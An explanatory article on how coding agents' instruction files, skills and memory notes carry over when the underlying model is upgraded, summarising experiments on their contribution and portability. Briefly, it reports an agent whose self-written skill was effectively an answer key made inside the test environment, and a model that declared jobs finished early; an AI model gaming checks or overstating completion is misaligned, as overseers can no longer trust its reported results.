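# Instruction files, skills and memory that AI agents keep when their model is replaced

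## What agents write down, and what happens to it when the model changes

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, look at the results and choose a next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, are agents for writing software. When an agent works on one project for months, instructions and notes accumulate. The owner writes down rules, someone turns a fiddly procedure into a checklist, and the agent keeps notes of its own. These are stored in ordinary files outside the model. Text or code that an agent loads again in later sessions is called persistent state.

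Projects tend to outlast the models used on them. When the owner switches to a newly released model, the agent's files stay where they were, so the new model starts from rules and notes written while its predecessor was in use. How much passes from the old model to the new one through these files depends first on what the files are and how a model comes to read them.

### Why each session starts blank

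A language model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model receives when it generates output. Within a session, the model can refer back to earlier exchanges because the harness, the software that assembles its input and runs its tools, keeps them in the context. This doesn't change the weights, so once the session ends and the harness stops supplying that text, the next session starts from the same weights as the last. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

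In December 2025 Letta, a company that sells memory software for agents, described three obstacles to updating a model's weights from an agent's daily work. Training on new material can damage what the model already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training also requires careful data selection and extensive human checking, which can't be repeated every time an agent learns a build command. And one set of weights may serve millions of users, so training it on one customer's work risks leaking that work to another. Letta named one exception, a code-completion model from the company Cursor that learns from user feedback, though it is updated for all users at once.

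Developers can't keep every past conversation in the context either, because the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is finite. GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens at its release in 2023. A million is now common among leading models, but months of work still exceed that. So developers store text outside the model, and the harness puts a selection of it back into the context.

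*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing small programs. When a second instance of GPT-4 confirmed that a program had completed its task, the harness saved the program in a skill library. For each new task, the harness retrieved the five most relevant programs. The researchers also gave the library to a different agent, AutoGPT, which had failed all twelve of its trials on four unfamiliar tasks. With the library, it succeeded in four of twelve. Both agents ran on GPT-4, so the library had moved to a new harness but not to a new model.

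A few months later, *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) treated the context window like a computer's main memory and outside storage like its disk, and the model moved text between the two through function calls. When the window was about 70% full, the system warned the model so that it could save what it needed. When the window filled up, the system replaced a batch of old messages in it with a summary. In a test with questions about earlier conversations, GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly with only a summary of them and 92.5% when it could search the full record through MemGPT.

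Research on skill libraries has since grown quickly. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviewed 124 papers, of which 2 dated from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. In these papers, the word "skill" has at least six meanings. One is a learned adapter, a small set of extra weights that works only with the model it was made for. Persistent state, as defined above, covers only text and code, so it excludes adapters.

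### Three kinds of persistent state

A coding agent reads **instruction files** when it starts work on a project. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md, and Codex looks for AGENTS.md. The entries tend to be short and plain. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), a primer by a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, gives the example "We use yarn, not npm." The owner is nominally the author, but the model often writes part of the file. Claude Code has a command that makes the model study the code and draft a first version, and a user can ask the model to add an entry at any time.

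The harness loads these files without input from the model. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md from the folder where the user starts it and from every folder above, then joins the texts with the outermost first. It adds the combined text as a user message after the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of the input). Anthropic tells users to treat the contents as context that the model will try to follow. For anything that must happen every time, it recommends a hook, a script that the harness runs regardless of the model's output. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex similarly joins the files from the project's root downwards, lets later text override earlier text, and stops adding files once the total reaches 32 kibibytes, unless the user raises the limit.

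**Skills** are stored procedures that an agent loads when a task calls for them. Anthropic introduced its format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (October 2025) and published it as an open standard that December. Codex builds on the same standard. A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which holds a description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts and reference material.

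At the start of a session, the model normally receives only a list of the available skills with a short description of each. It gets a skill's full instructions when the user calls for the skill or when the model judges from the description that it fits. Anthropic explains that the Claude Code harness then adds the whole text to the conversation as one message, which stays in view until the session ends. In Codex, the harness prompt reproduced by Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) instructs the model to open SKILL.md, read only as much as the workflow needs, and run any scripts in the folder rather than retype their code. The software decides what the model sees of an instruction file, but the model often decides whether to load a skill, so changing the model can affect whether a skill gets used at all, as well as how well it is followed.

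People write many skills, but agents write them too. One Claude Code command has the agent get a project's program running from a clean start, then save the successful steps as a skill for other agents working on the project.

**Memory notes** are summaries of past work that a model writes for later sessions. The two products differ more here. In Claude Code, memory is on by default in local sessions, and the model doing the work also writes the notes. It records the user's role, preferences and corrections, decisions about the project, and pointers to information kept elsewhere. An index file, MEMORY.md, lists what the notes contain. At the start of every session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is smaller, and the model opens individual notes when it needs them.

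Memory in Codex is off by default. Once the user enables it, Codex writes notes in the background after a conversation has been idle for a while. OpenAI's *Memories* lists separate settings for the model that extracts notes from each conversation and the model that merges them, and neither has to be the model that did the work. According to Daniel Vaughan's *The Memory Architecture Playbook* (2026), each session's developer instructions include a summary of about 5,000 tokens, and the agent searches a longer memory file by plain text matching when the summary lacks the information it needs.

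The writer of a piece of persistent state is the model that produced it, and a reader is a model that later uses it. In the simplest case, the writer is the old version and the reader is the new version. Codex's settings show how a third model can act between the writer and the reader.

### Weights and context as a pair

Letta describes an agent as a pair (*θ*, *C*), where *θ* stands for the model's weights and *C* for its context, including the system prompt, the tool definitions and the conversation so far. Under this definition, two copies of one model with different contexts can count as different agents. An agent can learn through training, which changes *θ*, or through better notes, which change *C*. Letta, which traces its beginnings to MemGPT, is building its business on the second method and predicts that learned context will outlast any single model.

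The files are not quite the same thing as *C*, though. The harness selects from them and adds the current request. If *F* stands for the files, *x* for the request and *h* for whatever the harness does to combine them, then *C* = *h*(*F*, *x*). An upgrade from model A to model B looks like this:

(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *h*(*F*, *x*)) → (*θ*<sub>B</sub>, *h*′(*F*, *x*))

The files *F* are the same on both sides, but the weights are different. The prime on *h* means the harness may also have changed.

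### A small project under two models

An invented example will help to keep the parts apart. A volunteer runs a lending library for tools, with a program that tracks drills and ladders, and uses a coding agent to maintain it. Under model A, the project acquired an instruction file with ten entries:

1. Loan records are in a PostgreSQL database; the table definitions are in `db/schema`.
2. Run `make test` before every commit.
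3. The tests fail unless the fake barcode scanner is running.
4. After changing three files, stop, write your progress to `PROGRESS.md` and start a new session.
5. Use British spelling in everything borrowers see.
6. Never write to the live database.
7. Late fees round down to the nearest ten pence.
8. Send reminders through version 2 of the mail service.
9. Ask before adding a new dependency.
10. Keep functions under 40 lines.

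There is also one skill, for publishing the tool catalogue on the library's website. A wrote it after doing the job once, and it consists of six steps and a script. A's memory notes fill a page and record that the reminder test fails on the last day of each month for a harmless reason, that the owner turned down a rewrite of the fee code in spring, and that borrowers' complaints are in a shared spreadsheet.

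Entry 7 is a fact about the project and stays true whichever model reads it. Entry 5 is a preference and applies for as long as the owner has it. Entry 4 works around a weakness in model A, which tended to rush and declare a job finished as its context filled up. Frequent fresh starts prevented this, but the file doesn't include that reason. Entry 4 depends on model A more than any other line in the file does, even though the owner wrote it rather than a model.

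When model B opens the project, all of this is inherited state. If B did the same work itself, the notes it made would be its own state. Several experiments compare the two.

### The upgrade, step by step

According to Anthropic, a Claude Code user can switch models by typing `/model` and picking a name from a menu, and the change applies at once. The model can also change without the user deciding to switch. Many users choose a model by a short alias, which Anthropic points to newer models over time unless the user pins an exact version. Anthropic also changes the default models. Its *Week 27 · June 29* (2026) release made Claude Sonnet 5 the default for several kinds of subscription.

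The switch replaces all of A's weights. Anything A worked out in a session but didn't save is now available only in the session's transcript. The files don't change. The instruction file and the skill are part of the project's repository, so a colleague who copies the repository gets both. Claude Code's memory notes stay on the owner's machine, so the colleague doesn't get them.

In B's first session, the harness loads the ten entries, the skill's description and the index of the notes. Claude Code stamps a note with the time of its last change, which helps B judge how old the note is. The stamp doesn't identify the model that wrote the note.

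An upgrade often changes the harness as well as the weights, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a difference. Claude Opus 5.5 requires Claude Code 2.1.280 or later, and Claude Code has been able to read AGENTS.md directly since version 2.1.277. Earlier versions read only CLAUDE.md unless the user linked the two files, according to an earlier edition of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Suppose the tool library keeps its ten entries only in AGENTS.md and its owner runs one of those earlier versions. Updating Claude Code to get Opus 5.5 may put the entries into the model's input for the first time. The model would then start using the information about the barcode scanner, and the owner might well attribute the change to the new weights. Codex can tie the model and the harness together even more closely. Blake Crosley's *Complete Codex CLI reference* dates Codex's current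 default model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to a particular release of the harness.

Some loading rules depend on the model. Claude Code loads instruction files in subfolders only when work reaches them. With a million-token window, the limit for these files is 200,000 characters on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but 150,000 on later models. Switching to a later model can therefore cut short a file that used to load in full, though Claude Code adds a note telling the model to read the rest. Codex limits its opening list of skills to about 2% of the context window, according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, so a model with a larger window can see more of a long list.

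What the agent writes down can also change. In the earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, Claude saved debugging insights and notes on architecture. In the current version, it skips architecture and debugging fixes because a model can work those out from the code. The update doesn't remove old notes, so a folder may still hold some that the current agent wouldn't write.

Vendors also adapt the harness to each model. Heule and Katz of Cursor describe in *Continually improving our agent harness* how they spend weeks fitting it to a new model's strengths and quirks. Tools and built-in prompts may change in the process. The separate model that some systems use to index notes for search may also change, and then the same request can bring up different notes.

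Entry 4 has a close parallel in a real harness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so its engineers added context resets. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this habit, and the resets "had become dead weight," according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. The engineers discovered this by testing the new model. The owner of a tool library probably won't run such a test, so entry 4 will keep interrupting B after every third file until somebody asks why it is there. Claude Code now has an audit command that looks for instructions written for older models, among other things. It proposes edits but changes the files only when the user asks.

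## Contribution: whether the files change what an agent achieves

Suppose model B repairs the tool library's fee code, and the repaired code rounds late fees down to the nearest ten pence, as entry 7 requires. B may have followed the entry, or it may have copied the rounding from a neighbouring function, in which case it would have got it right without the file. We can't tell which from one run. *SelfEvoSkill* (2026) raises the same problem about skills, since an agent that makes a mistake while following a skill might have made it without the skill too.

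The way out is to run the same model in the same harness on the same tasks, with the file and without it. Let *s*(*θ*, *C*) be the chance that a model with weights *θ* completes a task when it receives context *C*. The contribution of the files *F* is then

Δ<sub>*θ*</sub>(*F*) = the average over tasks of *s*(*θ*, *h*(*F*, *x*)) − *s*(*θ*, *h*(∅, *x*))

where ∅ stands for no files. The weights appear as a subscript because the same file can be worth a lot to one model and nothing to another. And because a model's output varies from run to run, the difference means little until the test covers many tasks.

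A file can affect more than whether an agent completes the task. Entry 3, about the fake barcode scanner, may only save B the time it would have spent working out why the tests fail. Entry 5 changes the spelling on the borrowers' pages, which no automatic test will detect. So the comparison has to cover success, the time, tokens or money used, and the manner of working, since any of these can change without the others.

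### Instruction files: same success, different bill

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on real programming tasks under three conditions: with no instruction file, with a file the agent wrote using its vendor's recommended command, and with a file the project's developers had written. The researchers took 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of issues from popular Python projects. Those projects had no instruction files of their own, so the researchers could test only agent-written files on them. To test developers' files, they built a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects. An agent solved a task if its code passed a set of tests.

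Model-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench and by 2% on the new tasks. Developers' files raised it by 2.4%. Each of these differences could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the two kinds of file is less likely to be (p = 0.038). The files had a much clearer effect on cost. Model-written files raised it by 20% to 23%, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

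The agents did act on the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. With a file, they also ran more tests, searched more and read more, and GPT-5.2 used between 14% and 22% more reasoning tokens. Three of the four models included a project overview in nearly all the files they wrote, but the overviews had no visible benefit, since agents with a file didn't reach the relevant code in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file and reread it when the text was already in its context.

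A smaller experiment also found no clear effect on success. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects, three times under each condition, for 288 scored runs. The agent received no files, the full AGENTS.md, or a set of wiki pages it could open as needed. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without files and 55.6% with either AGENTS.md or the wiki. Codex passed 58.8% without files, 56.9% with the full AGENTS.md and 52.9% with the wiki. Khatri estimates that a test this size would miss even a 30-point effect more than four times in ten, so the pass rates alone are weak evidence.

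In one near miss, the agent had to refresh a login token ahead of time but instead wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri attributes this to a poor design choice, and finds no case in which an agent failed because it lacked a fact about the project.

A file can change the cost of running an agent without changing how often it succeeds. This is partly because a file can change the result only where the agent is close to succeeding and the file supplies what it lacks. On most of Khatri's tasks, an agent either passed every run or failed every run. But a file can change the cost of any task, because the model processes the file's text again at each step, and an instruction to run the tests adds steps whether or not the agent would have solved the task without it.

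Some lines in an instruction file save the agent work. The AGENTS.md for opshin, a compiler project in Khatri's set, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with the full file, and it finished about 23% sooner with the file. This result comes from five tasks and an analysis that Khatri did after seeing the data, and Codex showed no such saving. The mechanism is still easy to follow, because the agent read that the suite was slow and ran selected tests instead.

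In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex redo a wider set of tasks, 124 small code changes from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell from 98.6 seconds to 70.3 and median output fell by 16.6%, while median input hardly changed. They didn't measure whether the code was correct, but they checked 50 results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt.

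Cost went up in one study, down in another and stayed roughly flat for Codex in the third. Differences in the tasks may account for some of this. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, and only projects whose files covered conventions, structure and purpose. They suspect that the file reduces how much the agent explores, but Gloaguen and colleagues looked for that effect and didn't find it. More likely, an instruction file has no single effect on cost, because it mixes lines that add work with lines that save it. For this reason, *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) objects to treating the file as one thing and compares categories of instruction separately.

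### Skills: large gains from experts, few from agents

The same test can give a very different result for skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks from eight fields. Each task has a program that checks the result and one or more curated skills, which contributors had written or chosen for that kind of problem. The researchers rejected skills that gave away the answer to the particular task. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with the skills and three times without, for 9,396 results in all. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

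Such gains come from giving agents a procedure they would otherwise have to improvise. In a task on flood risk, agents had to work out from river records which measuring stations were in danger. Without a skill, they made up their own statistical method and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose and the function calls to fit it, they passed 68.5% of the time. Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6 points), where models already know most of the procedures. That may also partly explain why instruction files do so little for success on Python projects.

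Expert skills can also do harm. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with them, typically because the skill prescribed a complicated method where a simple one would have worked. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested public software skills one at a time and found gains of up to 17.7 points and losses of up to 17.0. The harmful skills led agents to follow the skill's template even when it contradicted the explicit wording of the task. Li's survey of skill libraries reports that 39 of 49 skills made no improvement in an earlier version of that benchmark. Performance also depends on how skills are delivered to the agent. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) mixed the right skills for 84 SkillsBench tasks with distracting ones, and performance dropped substantially.

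For the question of what one model leaves to the next, the skills that agents write are the more important case. On three of the combinations, the SkillsBench researchers had the agent write its own skills before attempting the task, using Anthropic's skill-writing tool. These are the pass rates:

| Agent and model | No skill (%) | Agent's own skill (%) | Curated skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
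| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none, and bad advice was only part of the reason. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers read, the agent never opened the skill. In another case, the agent used up the run writing its skill and delivered nothing. Agents also trusted some skills that were wrong. One replaced a careful analysis of radar signals with a script whose limits were too loose to catch its own implausible output. The clearest success was suspect because the skill amounted to an answer key. The agent had written it inside the test environment and listed the components that needed fixing.

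The size of the deficit also depends on the set-up. The review *SoK* (2026) reports that an earlier version of SkillsBench, with 7,308 runs, found a deficit of only 1.3 points on average. In both versions, the agent wrote the skill without having tried the task, whereas an agent on a long project would normally write one after some experience with the task.

### Learning from practice

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) let agents practise before testing them. Its 180 tasks form 30 families, each built around one procedure. An agent worked through three tasks in a family, and after each attempt a separate model call used the record of the attempt and the checking program's feedback to write or revise a skill. The researchers then froze the skill library and gave the agent three harder tasks. One hid the need for the procedure in a broader request, one offered a tempting shortcut,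 and one required several skills together.

Averaged over ten models, success on the harder tasks fell by 2.56 points when agents used skills they had written from experience and revised after failures. When the agents revised the skills after every attempt, success rose by 0.44 points instead. Fixed skills that people had edited lowered success by a similar 2.44 points, but the researchers had deliberately left gaps in them, so this doesn't contradict the SkillsBench result.

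Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 38.9% of the practice tasks without skills and 48.9% when it repeated them with its finished skill library. On the harder tasks, the library lowered its success rate from 37.8% to 32.2%, because the skills contained fixes for problems it had already met. On average, condensed records of the earlier attempts helped most on the harder tasks. Agents with these records succeeded 37.6% of the time, against 34.7% with neither records nor skills, so something useful in the records was lost when they were turned into procedures.

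*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using a control that many experiments lack. It arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields so that earlier tasks might help with later ones. Agents that worked through the sequence, keeping their history and maintaining a skill library, generally beat agents that started afresh on each task. For two models in three of the fields, the researchers also ran the sequence with history and feedback but no skill-writing. In these runs, adding skill-writing made little difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.469 for fresh starts, 0.585 with history alone and 0.582 with history and skills.

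The results differed by type of task, which the average does not show. When the answer had to match exactly, agents with a skill library did better than agents with history alone in five of six comparisons and equally well in the other. On open-ended answers, the agents with history alone did better in five of six. A stored procedure seems to help most when there is one right way to present the result.

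### Testing the skill before storing it

In both experiments the agents received feedback on their work, but nobody tested the skills they wrote from it. When an agent saw that an attempt had failed, it wrote down what it took to be the lesson, and the text went into the library. Other methods do test the skills, and their reported results are better.

*SkillOpt* (2026) has one model carry out tasks while another proposes small edits to a skill. It keeps an edit only if the edit raises the score on a separate set of tasks reserved for this check. The finished skills are under 2,000 tokens long and contain one to four accepted edits. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) applies a similar rule to medical skills. It runs the old and new versions three times on each task and keeps the old one unless the new one scores higher. This comparison is the with-and-without test with the old version in place of an empty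 file.

*SkillRevise* (2026) comes closest to isolating the value of such checks. It runs skills that a model has written, diagnoses the failures and selects among revised versions. In most settings across three benchmarks, including SkillsBench, agents did better with the revised skills than with no skill or with skills written in one go. Model-written text of the kind that had no effect or did harm when stored untested became useful after testing and revision. The extra runs cost money, though, and agents still did better on some tasks with no skill.

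A check also has to measure the right thing. GPT-4's check in *Voyager*, the Minecraft agent, showed only that a program had worked once. Li points out that passing one such test doesn't prove a skill will work elsewhere, and that a model acting as judge can assess more but may wrongly approve text that merely satisfies its criteria. *SkillRevise* warns that revision can fit a skill too closely to the visible tests, and something similar happened to Opus 4.6 on its practice tasks.

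An edit that makes no real difference can also look like an improvement by chance. Suppose a model proposes five such edits. The scores of the original and the five edited versions then differ only by chance. Ties aside, there is a five in six chance that an edited version scores highest, and a rule that simply keeps the highest-scoring version will adopt it. *SAGE* (2026) addresses this by comparing old and new versions question by question and accepting an edit only when chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

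The reported gains also can't be ranked against each other. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that different papers ran SkillsBench with 85, 86 or 87 tasks, and that some of the shared tasks had changed in between. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on the same 20 tasks. Every method beat using no skill, but none was best on every task and model, and stronger models didn't reliably write better skills.

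### What an upgrade could preserve or lose

If a file contributes nothing under model A, the owner loses no benefit when model B replaces A. This is probably true of model-written project overviews and untested skills, and dropping them at an upgrade might save money. The best candidates to keep are agent-written skills that have raised scores on tasks other than the ones they came from. Specific instructions about tools and tests also have a demonstrated effect, though mainly on how the agent works and what that costs. Results from Lei and colleagues suggest that an owner who keeps the skills but deletes the records behind them may be deleting the more useful of the two.

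How much a file contributes depends on the model using it, even when the contribution is well tested. SkillsBench includes a model and its successor in the same harness, OpenHands. Curated skills raised the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.7 from 42.1% to 53.1%, and that of Opus 4.8 from 45.7% to 54.1%. The newer model did better without the skills and gained less from them, by 8.4 points instead of 11.1, but each pass rate is uncertain by about six points, so the difference in gains may be noise. The tasks on which a file can make a difference also vary between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted in Khatri's experiment, six were borderline for one agent and not for the other.

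The tool library's owner would therefore have to repeat the test with B. *Before the Next Rollout* (2026) makes such testing part of training. It measures what each skill contributes before and after a weight update, and it compares any edited library with the current one on the same tasks under the new weights.

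## Portability of memory notes

Suppose a volunteer asks model B why the tool library never modernised its fee code. Model A's notes record that the owner turned down a rewrite in spring, but B can't explain the owner's decision. A may never have written down the reason, or B may not have opened the right note or may have misunderstood it. We can't tell from the poor answer alone whether the switch from A to B contributed to it.

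Portability is how much of the benefit of a piece of state remains when a different model reads it. Measuring portability requires a baseline, and the two most obvious ones don't work.

One measure of portability is how well another model scores with the same notes. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) had two models answer questions from the same stored memories, produced by six memory systems. With A-MEM's memories, Gemini scored 88.4 and Qwen3-32B scored 72.8. With Mem0's, both scored 41.5. Qwen3-32B's lower score with A-MEM might mean that those memories don't suit it, or that it is worse at such questions and would have done no better with memories of its own.

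Comparing the new model's scores with and without the notes measures how much the notes contribute. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, procedures that the stronger GPT-4o had built up. On a travel-planning benchmark, the small model's completion rate rose by 5% and it needed 1.6 fewer steps on average. The procedures clearly helped, but this comparison doesn't show whether procedures from Qwen's own attempts would have helped more.

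The comparison we need is between B reading A's notes and B reading notes that B wrote from the same history. The reader is the same on both sides, so its general ability cancels out. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, turn this into a ratio, which they call retained performance after swap:

*R*(A → B) = (*a*(A, B) − *c*) / (*a*(B, B) − *c*)

Here *a*(A, B) is the accuracy of reader B with memory written by A, *a*(B, B) is B's accuracy with its own memory, and *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing. A value of 100% means B is as accurate with A's memory as with its own. The value can exceed 100%, and it can differ between A → B and B → A.

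### Two models swap memories

Goyal and Ray wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. Some questions are about plain facts. Others involve facts that changed, contradictory statements, chains of several relations, or things with more than one name. The names and values are random codes, so a model can't have learned them in training and *c* is practically zero. A program checks each answer for the exact code.

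The two models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, both with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They used four memory formats:

- the full transcript, which the reader processes whole for every question;
- the transcript cut into chunks of about 512 characters, from which a search picks eight per question;
- notes of up to 128 kibibytes that a model writes in its own words;
- a knowledge graph with a fixed schema, where a model fills in records such as "project A, deadline, [value]" using relation names that all models share.

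Only the notes and the knowledge graph are written by a model, so only these two can change when that model changes. The retained performance in the last column is the inherited score divided by the own score.

| Format | Reader | Own memory | Inherited memory | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Qwen | 0.472 | 0.339 | 72% |
| Notes | Llama | 0.376 | 0.475 | 126% |
| Fixed schema | Qwen | 0.988 | 0.988 | 100% |
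| Fixed schema | Llama | 0.846 | 0.845 | 100% |

Qwen scored 0.339 with Llama's notes and 0.472 with its own, a ratio of 0.72, or a loss of more than a quarter. Llama scored higher with Qwen's notes (0.475) than with its own (0.376), a ratio of 1.26. With the full transcript, Llama scored 0.712 and Qwen 0.911. With chunks retrieved by search, Llama scored 0.535 and Qwen 0.565.

### Why the average misleads

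An owner who changes models makes only one of the two switches, so they will see either the drop to 72% or the rise to 126%, even though the average of 99% suggests almost no change. Before collecting their main results, Goyal and Ray planned a test of this average and predicted that notes would lose more than five points of retained performance across the two directions. They calculated the ratio for each history separately and found a gain of 1.47 points, so the prediction failed.

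The two directions differ because Qwen wrote better notes. In a preliminary run with a limit of 160 kibibytes, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the questions and took up about 143 kibibytes, while Llama's kept 64.5% and took up 159. Llama therefore gained by inheriting Qwen's notes, and Qwen lost by inheriting Llama's. The ratio can be low even when B understands A's notes perfectly well, because B may have been able to write better ones itself.

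This matters for upgrades, which usually go from a weaker model to a stronger one. Judging by the transcript scores, the switch that resembles an upgrade, from Llama to Qwen, is also the one with the loss. An agent that made this switch and kept its notes would have dropped from 0.376 to 0.339, even though Qwen is far better than Llama at answering from the transcript.

Changing the model that wrote the fixed-schema records made little difference, 0.0004 on average with a margin of 0.0020 either way. The schema specifies in advance which relations to record and what to call them, and the rules for reading the records are also fixed. To record a deadline in the schema, a model only has to find the date, whereas a model writing notes has to decide whether to include the deadline, whether to merge it with something else and how to phrase it.

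However, Goyal and Ray built the schema from the same event fields they used to generate the histories, so it had a field for everything the questions would ask about. Schemas for real projects are less likely to be this complete. One for the tool library might well have a field for how late fees are rounded, but probably none for why the owner rejected a rewrite. The model also read the notes and the knowledge graph differently. It received the notes as about 111 kibibytes of text, but looked up the graph's records in a larger store.

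A more general schema did much worse in another experiment. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) stored web pages that an agent had visited, either whole, as summaries, or as records with fields such as trigger, action, outcome and lesson. The model that wrote the summaries and records didn't know what the later questions would be. Whole pages were more useful to the reading model than summaries or records, even when the context held the same total amount of text.

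### Where the answers went missing

To find out where the information was lost, Goyal and Ray repeated the questions under different conditions. In one, they gave the reader the exact stored items that contained the answer, so it didn't have to find them. If accuracy rises, the search had been failing. In another, they gave it the original event from the history. If accuracy rises further, the stored version had lost information. They attribute any remaining errors to the reader, though some may come from hard questions.

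| Format | Total loss | Writing | Retrieval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.584 | 0.467 (80%) | 0.036 (6%) | 0.081 (14%) |
| Searched chunks | 0.450 | 0.005 (1%) | 0.364 (81%) | 0.081 (18%) |

Most of the loss with notes happened while the model was writing them. When Qwen read Llama's notes, writing accounted for 88.8% of the loss. The chunks had lost almost nothing because they were copied word for word, but the search found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time. The search was deliberately simple, and a better one would presumably miss less.

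If an agent gives a wrong answer after its model is upgraded, the owner might blame the new model for a fact that the old model left out of the notes months earlier. Looking for the fact in the notes takes a minute and shows whether the old model left it out.

### A half-converted search index

An upgrade can also damage retrieval without changing any of the stored text. Many memory systems search with an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness stores a list for each chunk of text, converts each question in the same way and fetches the chunks with the closest lists. If the developers replace the embedding model, they have to convert every stored chunk again, because the numbers from the two models aren't comparable.

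Goyal and Ray replaced version 1.0 of the embedding model bge-large-en with version 1.5. Both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so an index will accept a mixture of the two without raising an error. Accuracy was 0.426 with the old index and 0.545 after a full conversion, a gain of 11.9 points. With half the chunks converted, the gain was only 5.0 points, about 42% of the full gain.

In this test, the mixed index was still better than the old one, but the improvement was smaller than with a fully converted index. Converting everything cost only about 1.3 cents per history, so the problem was easy to avoid. Goyal and Ray recommend building the new index separately and switching over once it is complete. The standard memory in Claude Code and Codex doesn't have this problem because neither searches with embeddings.

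### Repair needs the original history

The natural remedy for poor inherited notes is to have the new model rewrite them. Goyal and Ray tested two versions of this repair under three budgets, one giving the new model only the old notes and the other also giving it the original history. They counted a repair as successful if it brought the new model to at least 90% of its accuracy with notes written from scratch.

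The repair failed for all 48 histories in both directions when the model had no access to the history. Given the history, Qwen succeeded for 34 of the 48, at a median cost of $0.76 per success. Rewriting Llama's notes can't recover a deadline that Llama never recorded, but Qwen can find it in the transcript.

Llama failed on all 48 even with the history, because every attempt hit the output length limit. A higher limit might have changed that. Llama's failures without the history are also odd, since it had done better with Qwen's notes than with its own and there was little to repair. The rewriting itself probably caused those failures, so only the failures in the other direction are good evidence that missing facts can't be restored.

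The records behind a set of notes are also worth keeping because they may help repair the notes later. But full transcripts may contain private material that a short page of notes would not. Goyal and Ray suggest encrypting the transcripts, restricting access and setting a date for deletion.

### Newer models, smaller losses

Goyal and Ray's numbers come from one pair of small, older models from different families. A model and its successor from the same developer might write more alike. The histories are also full of arbitrary codes, which are easy to drop from a summary and impossible to guess afterwards. In a real software project, a model can often work out what a note leaves out by reading the code.

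Experiments with more recent models have found much smaller effects. *ContextFact* (Huang, Cai et al., 2026) combined five writers with five readers on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. Changing the writer for a given reader moved accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points, compared with 6.8 to 8.1 points for changing the reader of given memories. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 93.57% of the questions correctly with memories written by the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B and 93.96% with its own, a retained performance of 99.6%.

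Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, let models organise their notes in linked documents and then exchanged the documents between them. Three of the models served as both writer and reader, so we can work out the ratio for each swap:

| Reader | Own notes (%) | Notes inherited from | Accuracy (%) | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.34 | Gemini 3 Flash | 91.95 | 99.6% |
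| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.34 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.01 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.17 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.79 | 101.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.17 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.86 | 101.9% |
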